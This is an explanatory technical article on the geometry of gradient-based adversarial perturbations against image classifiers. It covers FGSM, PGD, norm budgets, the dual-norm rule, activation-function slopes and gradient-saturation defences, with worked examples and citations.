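# Geometry of Gradient-Based Adversarial Perturbations in Networks with Nonlinear Units

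## Units, gradients and adversarial perturbations

A gradient-based adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input that an attacker computes from the derivative of the network's output, to change that output as much as possible. The best-known cases come from image recognition. A network labels a photograph correctly, but after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, it labels the photograph incorrectly, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013. Designing models that resist it while staying accurate is still an open problem, according to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency.

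The geometry of these perturbations consists of their direction (which pixel values rise or fall, and in what proportion) and their size (how far the input must move for a given effect). Both depend on how the parts of the network compute.

### Inputs, units and classifiers

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, use a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point x in a space with 3,072 axes. A greyscale image needs only one axis per pixel, so brightening one pixel moves the point along one axis. A perturbation δ is an arrow from x to the point x + δ.

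A unit is the smallest computing element of the network. It holds one weight for each coordinate of its input, and the list of these weights is its weight vector w. The unit multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This sum z is the pre-activation. The unit applies an activation function g to it and outputs a = g(z). A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. An older one is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The derivative g'(z), here called the slope, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the pre-activation. Since w has as many entries as x, it is also an arrow in input space, with a length and a direction, and in an image network it can be displayed as a picture.

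A layer is a set of units that take the same input, and in a deep network the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class. Its outputs, which usually go through no activation function, are called logits, and the class with the largest logit is the network's prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as the network's confidence in each class.

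A decision boundary separates the region of input space where the network predicts class i from the region where it predicts class j. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define it as the set of inputs at which the two logits are equal. An attacker who wants a wrong label has to move the input x across such a boundary.

### Gradients and iso-response surfaces

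Suppose f is any single number that the network computes from x: one unit's output, a logit, the difference of two logits. The gradient ∇f is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input coordinate. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define it by what it does: it is the vector whose inner product with a tiny input change dx gives the resulting change in f. For a small but finite perturbation this holds approximately,

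f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·δ

so that among all arrows δ of the same ordinary length, the one pointing along ∇f raises f most. When there are several outputs, as in a layer, each has its own gradient, and stacking these as the rows of a matrix gives the Jacobian J. Multiplying J by δ then gives the approximate change in all outputs at once.

An iso-response surface is the set of inputs that give f the same value. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, borrow the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters look for sets of stimuli that produce the same response in a nerve cell. In an n-dimensional input space, the surface generally has n − 1 dimensions, so in two dimensions it is a curve, like a contour line on a map. The decision boundary between two classes is also an iso-response surface, on which the difference between their logits is zero.

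For example, the iso-response curves of the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂² are ellipses centered on the origin. At the point (1, 1), the function equals 3 and its gradient is (2, 4). The direction (2, −1) is tangent to the ellipse at that point and perpendicular to the gradient, since 2·2 + 4·(−1) = 0. A step of length 0.1 along the gradient raises f by 0.465, while a step of the same length along the tangent raises it by only 0.012. The second increase is not zero because the ellipse curves away from the tangent.

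Paiton and colleagues use the chain rule to show that the right angle in the example holds in general. Let γ(t) be any path that stays on the iso-response surface. Then f(γ(t)) is constant, so its derivative with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative equals ∇f·γ'(t), the inner product of the gradient with the path's direction of travel. So wherever the gradient is not zero, it is perpendicular to every path within the surface. An attack that takes small steps along the gradient therefore crosses the iso-response surfaces at right angles, at least until it reaches the limit on the size of the perturbation, so one can predict its route from the shape of the surfaces.

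### The size of a perturbation

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it, and three norms are common. The l2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The l1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7.

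In high dimensions, a perturbation that looks negligible under one norm may be sizeable under another. For example, changing each of the 3,072 numbers in the small colour image by 1/255, a single brightness level on the usual 8-bit scale, gives a perturbation with an l-infinity size of about 0.004, an l2 size of about 0.22 and an l1 size of about 12.

An attack usually has a budget ε, the maximum size of the perturbation. In the survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the allowed set as all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε for which the changed image x + δ still has pixel values between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, the budget alone allows a disc under l2, a square under l-infinity and a diamond under l1. The farthest point of a square in a given direction is generally a corner, while the farthest point of a disc lies in exactly that direction from the centre, so the choice of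 norm helps determine which perturbation is best for the attacker.

### From adversarial examples to FGSM and PGD

An adversarial example is an input to which an attacker has added such a perturbation. NIST traces early instances to 1988 and, for spam filters built on linear classifiers, to 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 that gradient optimisation is an effective way to produce adversarial examples. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), studied malware detection in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they reposted in 2017. They started from a malicious PDF file and followed the gradient step by step to lower the detector's score. Whenever a step took the file beyond a maximum distance from the original, the procedure moved it back to the edge of the permitted region.

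Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation in the l2 norm that makes the network give a chosen wrong label, rather than fixing the perturbation's maximum size in advance. They could not solve this exactly, so they used the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the wrong label. This produced pictures that looked unchanged but that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich".

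They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One small sigmoid network misclassified every training image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. The direction of the adversarial changes, rather than their size, must therefore cause the errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain that noise has so little effect because the expected inner product between zero-mean noise and any fixed vector is zero, so on average noise does not move the image in the direction that causes errors.

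The same paper argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and it offered a much cheaper attack. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label y falls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x' = x + ε·sgn(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input, and sgn replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. Every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The step ignores the relative sizes of the derivatives, so gradients of (2, 4) and (2, 0.01) give the same perturbation. Computing ∇ₓL takes one pass of backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure also used to train the network, but with derivatives taken with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. This requires access to the network's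 internals, and NIST calls an attack with such access a white-box attack. Attackers without that access can estimate the gradient from queries or compute the perturbation on a substitute network.

Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a single-layer softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9% with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. In their demonstration on photographs, an ε of 0.007 changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

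One step is only as good as the gradient at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones and computes the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In the notation used here the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sgn(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity budget this only means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 1. For an l2 budget the usual step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it has grown longer. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget and not from x.

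Recomputing the gradient matters more the faster it turns. In the toy function above, the first step of 0.1 along the gradient turns it by about one degree. In networks, the gradient can turn faster. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive PGD steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In a normally trained model, the similarity was moderate at first and fell during the attack, so the first gradient became steadily less reliable. In a model trained to withstand perturbations of ε = 0.1, the similarity stayed high throughout.

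There is not always a single best direction. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were nearly the same, but the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Some of the successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. That gradient describes how the loss changes near the image, so it becomes less informative as the perturbation budget grows.

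Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that an attack such as PGD perturbs using the network's current weights. Formally, it seeks the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss within the perturbation budget. In the maxout experiment on MNIST, an early version based on FGSM cut the error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training is among the few defences that have remained effective against stronger attacks, but NIST notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

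### Pointwise and population nonlinearities

Activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid depend only on the unit's own pre-activation. In their 2020 paper, Paiton and colleagues call these pointwise nonlinearities and contrast them with population nonlinearities, in which a unit's output also depends on the other units in its layer. One example is divisive normalisation, a model from neuroscience in which the activity of a group of cells scales down each cell's response. Another is sparse coding, in which units compete to account for the input.

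Two units are enough to see the difference. Let the input have two coordinates, give unit 1 the weight vector (1, 0) and unit 2 the weight vector (0, 1), and set both biases to zero, so that z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂. At the input (2, 1) a ReLU version of unit 1 outputs 2. Move the input to (2, 2), at right angles to unit 1's weight vector, and the output is still 2. Now replace the ReLU by a simple divisive normalisation,

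a₁ = z₁² / (1 + z₁² + z₂²)

and the same move lowers unit 1's output from 0.67 to 0.44, although its own pre-activation has not changed at all. Unit 2 has become more active and has pushed it down.

At (2, 1), the gradient of the ReLU unit is its weight vector, (1, 0). The gradient of the normalised unit is about (0.22, −0.22), which points 45 degrees away from the weight vector and is less than a third as long. Where the ReLU unit is active, its iso-response curves are straight lines perpendicular to (1, 0). Those of the normalised unit are hyperbolas that bend away from the origin.

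The weights are the same in both cases, but an attacker trying to raise unit 1's output would start in a different direction in each, and a perturbation of the same size would raise the output by a different amount. How do the weights and the nonlinearity each contribute to the direction and size of an adversarial perturbation?

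## Why the perturbation of a single unit follows its weight vector

For a single unit with a pointwise nonlinearity, the chain rule separates the two contributions. A small change in the coordinate xᵢ changes the pre-activation z by wᵢ times as much, and a small change in z changes the output a by g'(z) times as much. The derivative of a with respect to xᵢ is therefore g'(z)wᵢ, and listing these derivatives for all coordinates gives the gradient:

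∇a = g'(z)w

The gradient is w multiplied by a single number, the activation function's slope g'(z). The slope can lengthen, shorten or reverse w, but the result always lies on the same line. If w = (3, 4), a slope of 1 gives the gradient (3, 4), a slope of 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.8) and a slope of −0.2 gives (−0.6, −0.8). The input x affects the gradient only through the slope, so the line is the same for every image.

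### Flat iso-response surfaces

Since the gradient lies on the same line everywhere and is perpendicular to the iso-response surfaces, these should all face the same way, and a short calculation by Paiton and colleagues confirms it. Take any perturbation δ that is perpendicular to the weight vector, so that w·δ = 0. Then

g(w·(x + δ) + b) = g(w·x + b + w·δ) = g(w·x + b)

and the output stays exactly the same, however large δ is. In an n-dimensional input space the perturbations with w·δ = 0 fill n − 1 dimensions. Added to x, they form a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The calculation never uses the shape of g, so it holds for a ReLU, a sigmoid or any other pointwise function.

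If g is strictly increasing, this hyperplane is the whole iso-response surface, because any input off the hyperplane has a different z and so a different output. A ReLU is not strictly increasing below its threshold, where its output is 0 throughout a half-space. A function that rises and then falls can give the same output on two parallel hyperplanes.

The activation function changes the spacing between hyperplanes of constant output. Two hyperplanes whose pre-activations differ by Δz lie Δz/‖w‖₂ apart. For a sigmoid unit with ‖w‖₂ = 5, the hyperplanes for outputs of 0.5 and 0.6 are about 0.08 apart, while those for 0.8 and 0.9 are about 0.16 apart. An attacker therefore has to move the input twice as far in the same direction for the second increase of 0.1.

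### The best perturbation under each norm

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the unit's output as much as possible using a perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. If g is increasing, the output is largest when z is largest. The perturbation changes z by exactly w·δ, so the attacker only has to maximise this inner product. The δ that maximises it depends on which norm is used.

The dot product w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. The cosine is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so if the l2 norm of δ is at most ε, the perturbation that raises z the most is εw/‖w‖₂, which raises it by ε‖w‖₂.

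The l-infinity norm limits each coordinate separately, so each term wᵢδᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ|. Every term reaches this limit when δ = ε·sign(w). This is therefore the best perturbation, and it raises z by ε‖w‖₁.

Under the l1 norm, the absolute changes to all coordinates can sum to at most ε. Moving coordinate i by a given amount changes z by |wᵢ| times that amount, so the attacker increases z most by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. This raises z by ε‖w‖∞.

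In every case the rise is ε times the norm of w that is dual to the norm defining the budget. The dual of the lp norm is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) states the same rule for a whole network, where an lp perturbation of size ε raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖q. This is only a first-order approximation, whereas for one unit with an increasing g, the perturbations above are the best possible for a budget of any size.

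The same formula gives the smallest perturbation that brings the unit to its threshold at z = 0. Its size is |z|/‖w‖q, the distance from z to 0 divided by the largest change in z that a perturbation of size 1 can produce.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the exact case with logistic regression, which amounts to a single sigmoid unit. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. It adds the same perturbation to every 3 and the negative of that perturbation to every 7. As an image, this pattern of weight signs has no recognisable connection to either digit.

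The closed form for the worst case also simplifies adversarial training for this unit, because the adversarial loss can be computed without running an attack. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−yz)). The strongest l-infinity attack lowers yz by ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − yz)). Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with l1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss. That penalty remains however well the unit classifies an example, whereas the effect of the adversarial term fades once the margin is wide enough.

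### A worked example

Let w = (3, 4), b = 0, x = (1, −0.5) and ε = 0.1. The pre-activation is 3·1 + 4·(−0.5) = 1. The three norms of w are ‖w‖₂ = 5, ‖w‖₁ = 7 and ‖w‖∞ = 4, which gives these results:

| Budget norm | Best δ | Rise in z | Angle to w | Sigmoid output: linear estimate | Sigmoid output: true rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 | 0° | 0.098 | 0.087 |
| l-infinity | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 8° | 0.138 | 0.114 |
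| l1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 | 37° | 0.079 | 0.071 |

The perturbation (0.08, −0.06) has the same l2 length as the first one in the table, but it is perpendicular to w, so it leaves z at exactly 1.

For a ReLU unit, the output rises by exactly as much as z, since z stays positive. For a sigmoid, the linear estimate multiplies the rise in z by the slope at the starting point, which is 0.197. Under l2 this gives a rise of 0.098, but the output actually rises by 0.087, from 0.731 to 0.818. The estimate is too high because the sigmoid becomes flatter as z grows from 1 to 1.5. This flattening reduces the size of the rise but doesn't change which perturbation of l2 length 0.1 raises the output most.

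### How closely the signed perturbation follows the weights

Only the l2 perturbation points exactly along w. The inner product of w and sign(w) is ‖w‖₁, and if no weight is zero, sign(w) has length √d in d dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

cos(w, sign(w)) = ‖w‖₁ / (√d·‖w‖₂)

The cosine between the signed perturbation and the weight vector equals 1 when all weights have the same absolute value, and it is low when a few weights are much larger than the rest. For example, with one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.01, the cosine is about 0.2 and the angle is nearly 79 degrees. The signed perturbation changes all 100 coordinates by the same amount, although the first contributes about half of the rise in z.

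When the weights are drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian, the cosine approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, as d grows. Lei (2026) derives this from the formula above in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*. By the law of large numbers, ‖w‖₁/d tends to the mean absolute weight and ‖w‖₂²/d to the mean squared weight. The cosine therefore tends to the mean absolute weight divided by the root-mean-square weight, and this also holds for other symmetric distributions.

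A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which is small in a high-dimensional space because two random directions there are almost perpendicular (Anderson and Berg, 2017, *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*). The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 1/√d, or 0.02 for an image with 3,072 numbers.

Anderson and Berg also measured the angle in a trained image classifier whose weights are +1 or −1, the signs of underlying continuous weights. The angles between the continuous weight vectors and their signs were close to 37 degrees, though slightly larger in the higher layers. The continuous weights were roughly Gaussian in every layer except the first. The first layer receives the image, so 0.80 is only a rough guide for a unit that an attacker reaches directly through the pixels.

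The l1 perturbation deviates much further from w. Its cosine with w is ‖w‖∞/‖w‖₂, only about 0.07 for 3,072 Gaussian weights. This perturbation is still the most effective for a given l1 norm.

### The path of an iterative attack

The angle between w and sign(w) also affects the path PGD takes. Paiton and colleagues consider an l-infinity version of PGD that attacks one unit with steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign. The gradient of a pointwise unit lies along w, so the attack moves parallel to w until a coordinate reaches the bound.

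In the worked example, the perturbation grows in the ratio 3 to 4 until it reaches (0.075, 0.1), where z has risen by 0.625. The second coordinate is then at its limit, so only the first grows, until the perturbation is (0.1, 0.1) and z has risen by 0.7. The path bends even though the gradient never changes direction. PGD with signed steps moves along the diagonal from the start and reaches the same corner.

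Raw steps can take a long time to bring thousands of coordinates to the bound, because a coordinate whose weight is a hundredth of the largest needs about a hundred times as many steps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared raw and signed steps on an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. After seven steps, signed PGD had brought 86.9% of the pixel values to the bound and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 43.2%. Raw steps had brought 59.1% to the bound, left many others unchanged, and reduced the accuracy to 44.5%.

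They then changed the raw version to keep an unclipped running total and clip only the copy that goes into the network. This attack was slightly stronger than signed PGD, reducing accuracy to 42.9% with 70.6% of the values at the bound. For a single unit with an increasing g, the change would make no difference because each coordinate always moves in the same direction. In a network, the derivative for a pixel can change sign during the attack, so the best perturbation need not be the one that pushes the most pixels to the bound.

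### Growth with input dimension

The l-infinity result is the basis of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. If the average absolute weight is m and the input has n coordinates, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, so the signed perturbation raises z by εmn, which grows with n, while its l-infinity size stays at ε. With enough pixels, many changes too small to notice individually add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a kind of "accidental steganography," in which a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

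The effect grows in proportion to n only if m stays fixed, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that in practice m shrinks as n grows. The usual initialization draws each weight with a variance of 1/n, or a small multiple of it, to keep the outputs of units with many inputs from becoming too large. This makes m shrink as 1/√n, so the effect of the perturbation grows as √n.

If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the change in z has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. The signed perturbation also moves every pixel by ε, but it changes z by ε‖w‖₁. For Gaussian weights of any scale, this is larger than the standard deviation by a factor of about 0.80√n. The factor is about 22 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and 44 for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers. This difference helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' network withstood noise that was larger than the adversarial changes.

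Under a fixed l2 budget, the rise in z does not grow with the number of pixels n, because ‖w‖₂ stays about the same when the weights shrink as 1/√n. But a fixed l2 budget also allows less change per pixel as n grows. Keeping the typical change per pixel constant requires a budget that grows as √n, and the rise in z then grows at the same rate.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth also holds at the start of training for a broad class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The average l1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size. Strong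 adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually stopped it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then.

The task did not require this result, because copied pixels add no information. A unit could divide each of its old weights equally among the copies of the corresponding pixel. It would then compute the same z with the same ‖w‖₁ and be no more vulnerable than on the small image. Ordinary training evidently does not find such weights.

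Real high-resolution images contain detail that copying pixels does not add. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced large images of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, and found that the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks succeeded fell as resolution rose. The linear account also predicts a fall, since the mean squared change per pixel shrinks as 1/n if the l2 distance to the boundary stays the same.

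The experiment also weakens a rival theory, which attributes adversarial examples to the concentration of probability in high-dimensional spaces. That theory assumes that each class of images is spread fairly evenly over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that each class instead occupies a share of the space that shrinks rapidly as resolution rises, which makes the theory's guarantee vacuous. They leave open whether the trend they found comes mainly from the data and its geometry or from the network architecture.

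### Attacks confined to part of the input

Each image size in these experiments needs its own network with its own weights, so the number of coordinates and the size of the weights change together. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) avoided this by keeping the network fixed and letting the attacker change only a random subset of the coordinates. The average absolute weight then stays the same by construction, as Goodfellow and colleagues' argument requires.

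For a linear classifier the prediction follows from the dual norm. If the attacker controls d of the n coordinates, only their weights count, and the smallest successful perturbation has size |z|/‖w_V‖q, where w_V contains just those d weights. The q-th power of ‖w‖q is a sum of n terms, |w₁|^q + … + |wₙ|^q. A random subset of d terms has an average sum of d/n times the total, so ‖w_V‖q is about (d/n)^(1/q)·‖w‖q. The success of an attack should then depend on the budget and the number of coordinates only through the combination

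ε·(d/n)^(1/q)

An attacker who can perturb only a hundredth of the coordinates needs a hundred times the perturbation budget for the same success rate under l-infinity (q = 1), and ten times the budget under l2 (q = 2).

Godfrey and colleagues ran PGD against three networks: a small one for MNIST, a larger one for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, a standard classifier for ImageNet photographs, whose inputs had 150,528 coordinates. For ImageNet they attacked 10,000 images, with a new random subset of coordinates for each. When they plotted the success rate against ε, the curves for different values of d/n lay far apart. After they rescaled ε by d/n for l-infinity attacks, or by √(d/n) for l2 attacks, the curves almost coincided. The same happened with the other two networks.

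This is good evidence for the linear account, because the exponent changed with the norm as the dual norm predicts. An l2 experiment alone would have been weaker evidence, since several other theories also predict the square root. However, the subsets were random, and an attacker who chooses the coordinates well can do better.

The prediction partly failed for l1 attacks. Here q is infinite, so (d/n)^(1/q) equals 1 and the formula predicts that the number of available coordinates makes no difference. But an l1 attack on a linear classifier changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and a small random subset usually doesn't include that coordinate. The averaging argument doesn't apply here because it requires a sum of many terms, and ‖w‖∞ is a maximum.

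### From one unit to a network

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear account to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. For a single unit, the best direction for a perturbation is the same at every input, and units with similar weights have similar best directions. They made adversarial examples with a maxout network and tested them on two other MNIST classifiers: a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its last step, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to the distance between the input and a stored point. On images that the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

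Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested whether whole networks also respond linearly, using three ImageNet classifiers. In a linear classifier, adding δ to an image changes the score by the same amount as adding it to a blank input, but in these networks the two changes were unrelated. Close to the image, the score did change almost linearly along the adversarial direction, with errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of a model that assumes linearity everywhere. Luo and colleagues concluded that the networks are linear only locally, for small changes to the part of the image that shows a recognised object.

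*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes even local linearity. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and the linear explanation, taken strictly, requires an image and its FGSM example to lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions and that the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. These findings refute exact linearity but do not conflict with the results of Luo and colleagues or Godfrey and colleagues, since a function made of many short linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall if its slope changes little from piece to piece.

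Another objection is that linearity in high dimensions does not fully explain adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) traces this objection to Tanay and Griffin, who argued in 2016 that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the second coordinate is zero in all the data, and compare two units without biases, one with weights (1, 0) and the other with weights (1, 5). They give the same output for every data point, but from the point (1, 0), the smallest l2 perturbation that reaches the threshold has length 1 for the first unit and only about 0.2 for the second.

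## How the shape of the activation function changes the gradient

The activation function affects a single unit's gradient, g'(z)w, only through the slope g'(z). With some activation functions, the slope can be zero or negative. An attack that follows the gradient may then fail to move the input, or move it in the wrong direction, even when a small perturbation would change the output a lot.

### Slopes of six common functions

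In the table, s(z) is the sigmoid, φ(z) is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z. The second derivative g''(z) measures how fast the slope changes.

| Function | g(z) | Slope g'(z) | Range of the slope | Largest g''(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z above 0, otherwise 0 | 1 above 0, 0 below | 0 or 1 | slope jumps by 1 at z = 0 |
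| Leaky ReLU | z above 0, kz below | 1 above 0, k below | k or 1 | slope jumps by 1 − k at z = 0 |
| Sigmoid | s(z) | s(z)(1 − s(z)) | 0 to 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | s(z) | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| SiLU | z·s(z) | s(z)(1 + z(1 − s(z))) | −0.10 to 1.10 | 0.50 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | Φ(z) + zφ(z) | −0.13 to 1.13 | 0.80 |

Softplus rounds off the corner of the ReLU. SiLU (also called Swish) and GELU multiply z by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and both approach the ReLU when z is far from zero.

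The gradient of an inactive ReLU unit, one with z below 0, is exactly zero. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope k there, often 0.01. A sigmoid flattens at both ends, which is called saturation. Its slope is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.0066 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10.

SiLU and GELU can also reverse the gradient. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28. SiLU decreases to the left of this point, so its slope there is negative. GELU has a shallower minimum of −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) attributes this dip to the term zφ(z) in the slope. This term is negative when z is negative, and below z ≈ −0.75 it outweighs the positive term Φ(z).

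At an input where a unit with weights w = (3, 4) has pre-activation z = −2, the unit's gradient is (0.36, 0.48) with a softplus, (0, 0) with a ReLU, and (−0.27, −0.36) with a SiLU. The SiLU unit's output is −0.24, and an attacker who follows the gradient to raise it will lower z, so the output rises toward 0 but never reaches it. With an l2 budget of 1, this route ends at z = −7 with an output of −0.006, while the opposite direction leads to z = 3 and an output of 2.86. Following the gradient gives the higher output only for budgets below about 0.36. For SiLU and GELU, the best direction can therefore reverse as the budget grows.

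### Curvature along the weight vector

Differentiating g'(z)wᵢ once more, with respect to xⱼ, gives g''(z)wᵢwⱼ. The matrix of all these second derivatives, the Hessian, is

∇²a = g''(z)wwᵀ

where wwᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢwⱼ. For w = (3, 4) its rows are (9, 12) and (12, 16). To second order, a perturbation δ changes the output by

g'(z)(w·δ) + ½g''(z)(w·δ)²

and δ appears here only through w·δ. The response therefore bends only along w.

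The curvature of g changes how far an attacker must move along the line. The step must be longer than the one estimated from the slope at the starting point where a sigmoid flattens, but it can be shorter for a softplus, which gets steeper as z rises. For a softplus unit with ‖w‖₂ = 5 at z = 0, raising the output by 0.2 takes an l2 step of 0.073, compared with an estimate of 0.080.

A general formula gives the same answer. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use a lemma that bounds the smallest l2 perturbation for a required rise c from below and above, assuming that the function is nearly quadratic near the input. The lower bound uses the full length of the gradient, and the upper bound uses only its component along the direction of greatest curvature. In a single unit with positive g''(z), the gradient and the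 direction of greatest curvature both lie along w, so the two bounds coincide:

‖δ‖₂ = (‖∇a‖₂/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖∇a‖₂²) − 1), with ν = g''(z)‖w‖₂²

For the softplus unit this gives 0.073, correct to three decimals. For a fixed slope and rise c, a larger ν means a shorter step.

### Why a zero gradient does not make a unit safe

The distance from an input to a unit's threshold, |z|/‖w‖q, does not depend on the activation function's slope. For a ReLU unit with w = (3, 4) and z = −0.3, the gradient is zero and so is its sign, so FGSM adds no perturbation. Yet a step of length 0.06 along w reaches the threshold, and a step of length 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.2.

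With a sigmoid, a defender can shrink the gradient almost without limit while leaving the threshold in place. For example, if w = (3, 4) and z = 1, the threshold is 0.2 away and the gradient has length 0.98. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 20 raises the pre-activation to 20 and reduces the slope to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient becomes nearly five million times shorter, but the threshold is still 0.2 away.

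FGSM fails at z = 20 because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds s(20) to exactly 1, so the product s(z)(1 − s(z)) is exactly 0. A tiny slope alone would not stop FGSM, because it uses only the signs of the gradient, and g'(z)w has the same signs as w for any positive slope. Dividing z by 20 before computing the gradient restores a slope of 0.197 without changing the gradient's direction.

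### The saturation defence

In March 2017, Nayebi and Ganguli proposed saturation as a defence in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They took the idea from nerve cells, whose branches add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly before switch-like effects take over. They penalised each unit during training according to how far its pre-activation was from the nearest flat part of the activation function. For a ReLU the penalty was the unit's output, and for a sigmoid it was the slope.

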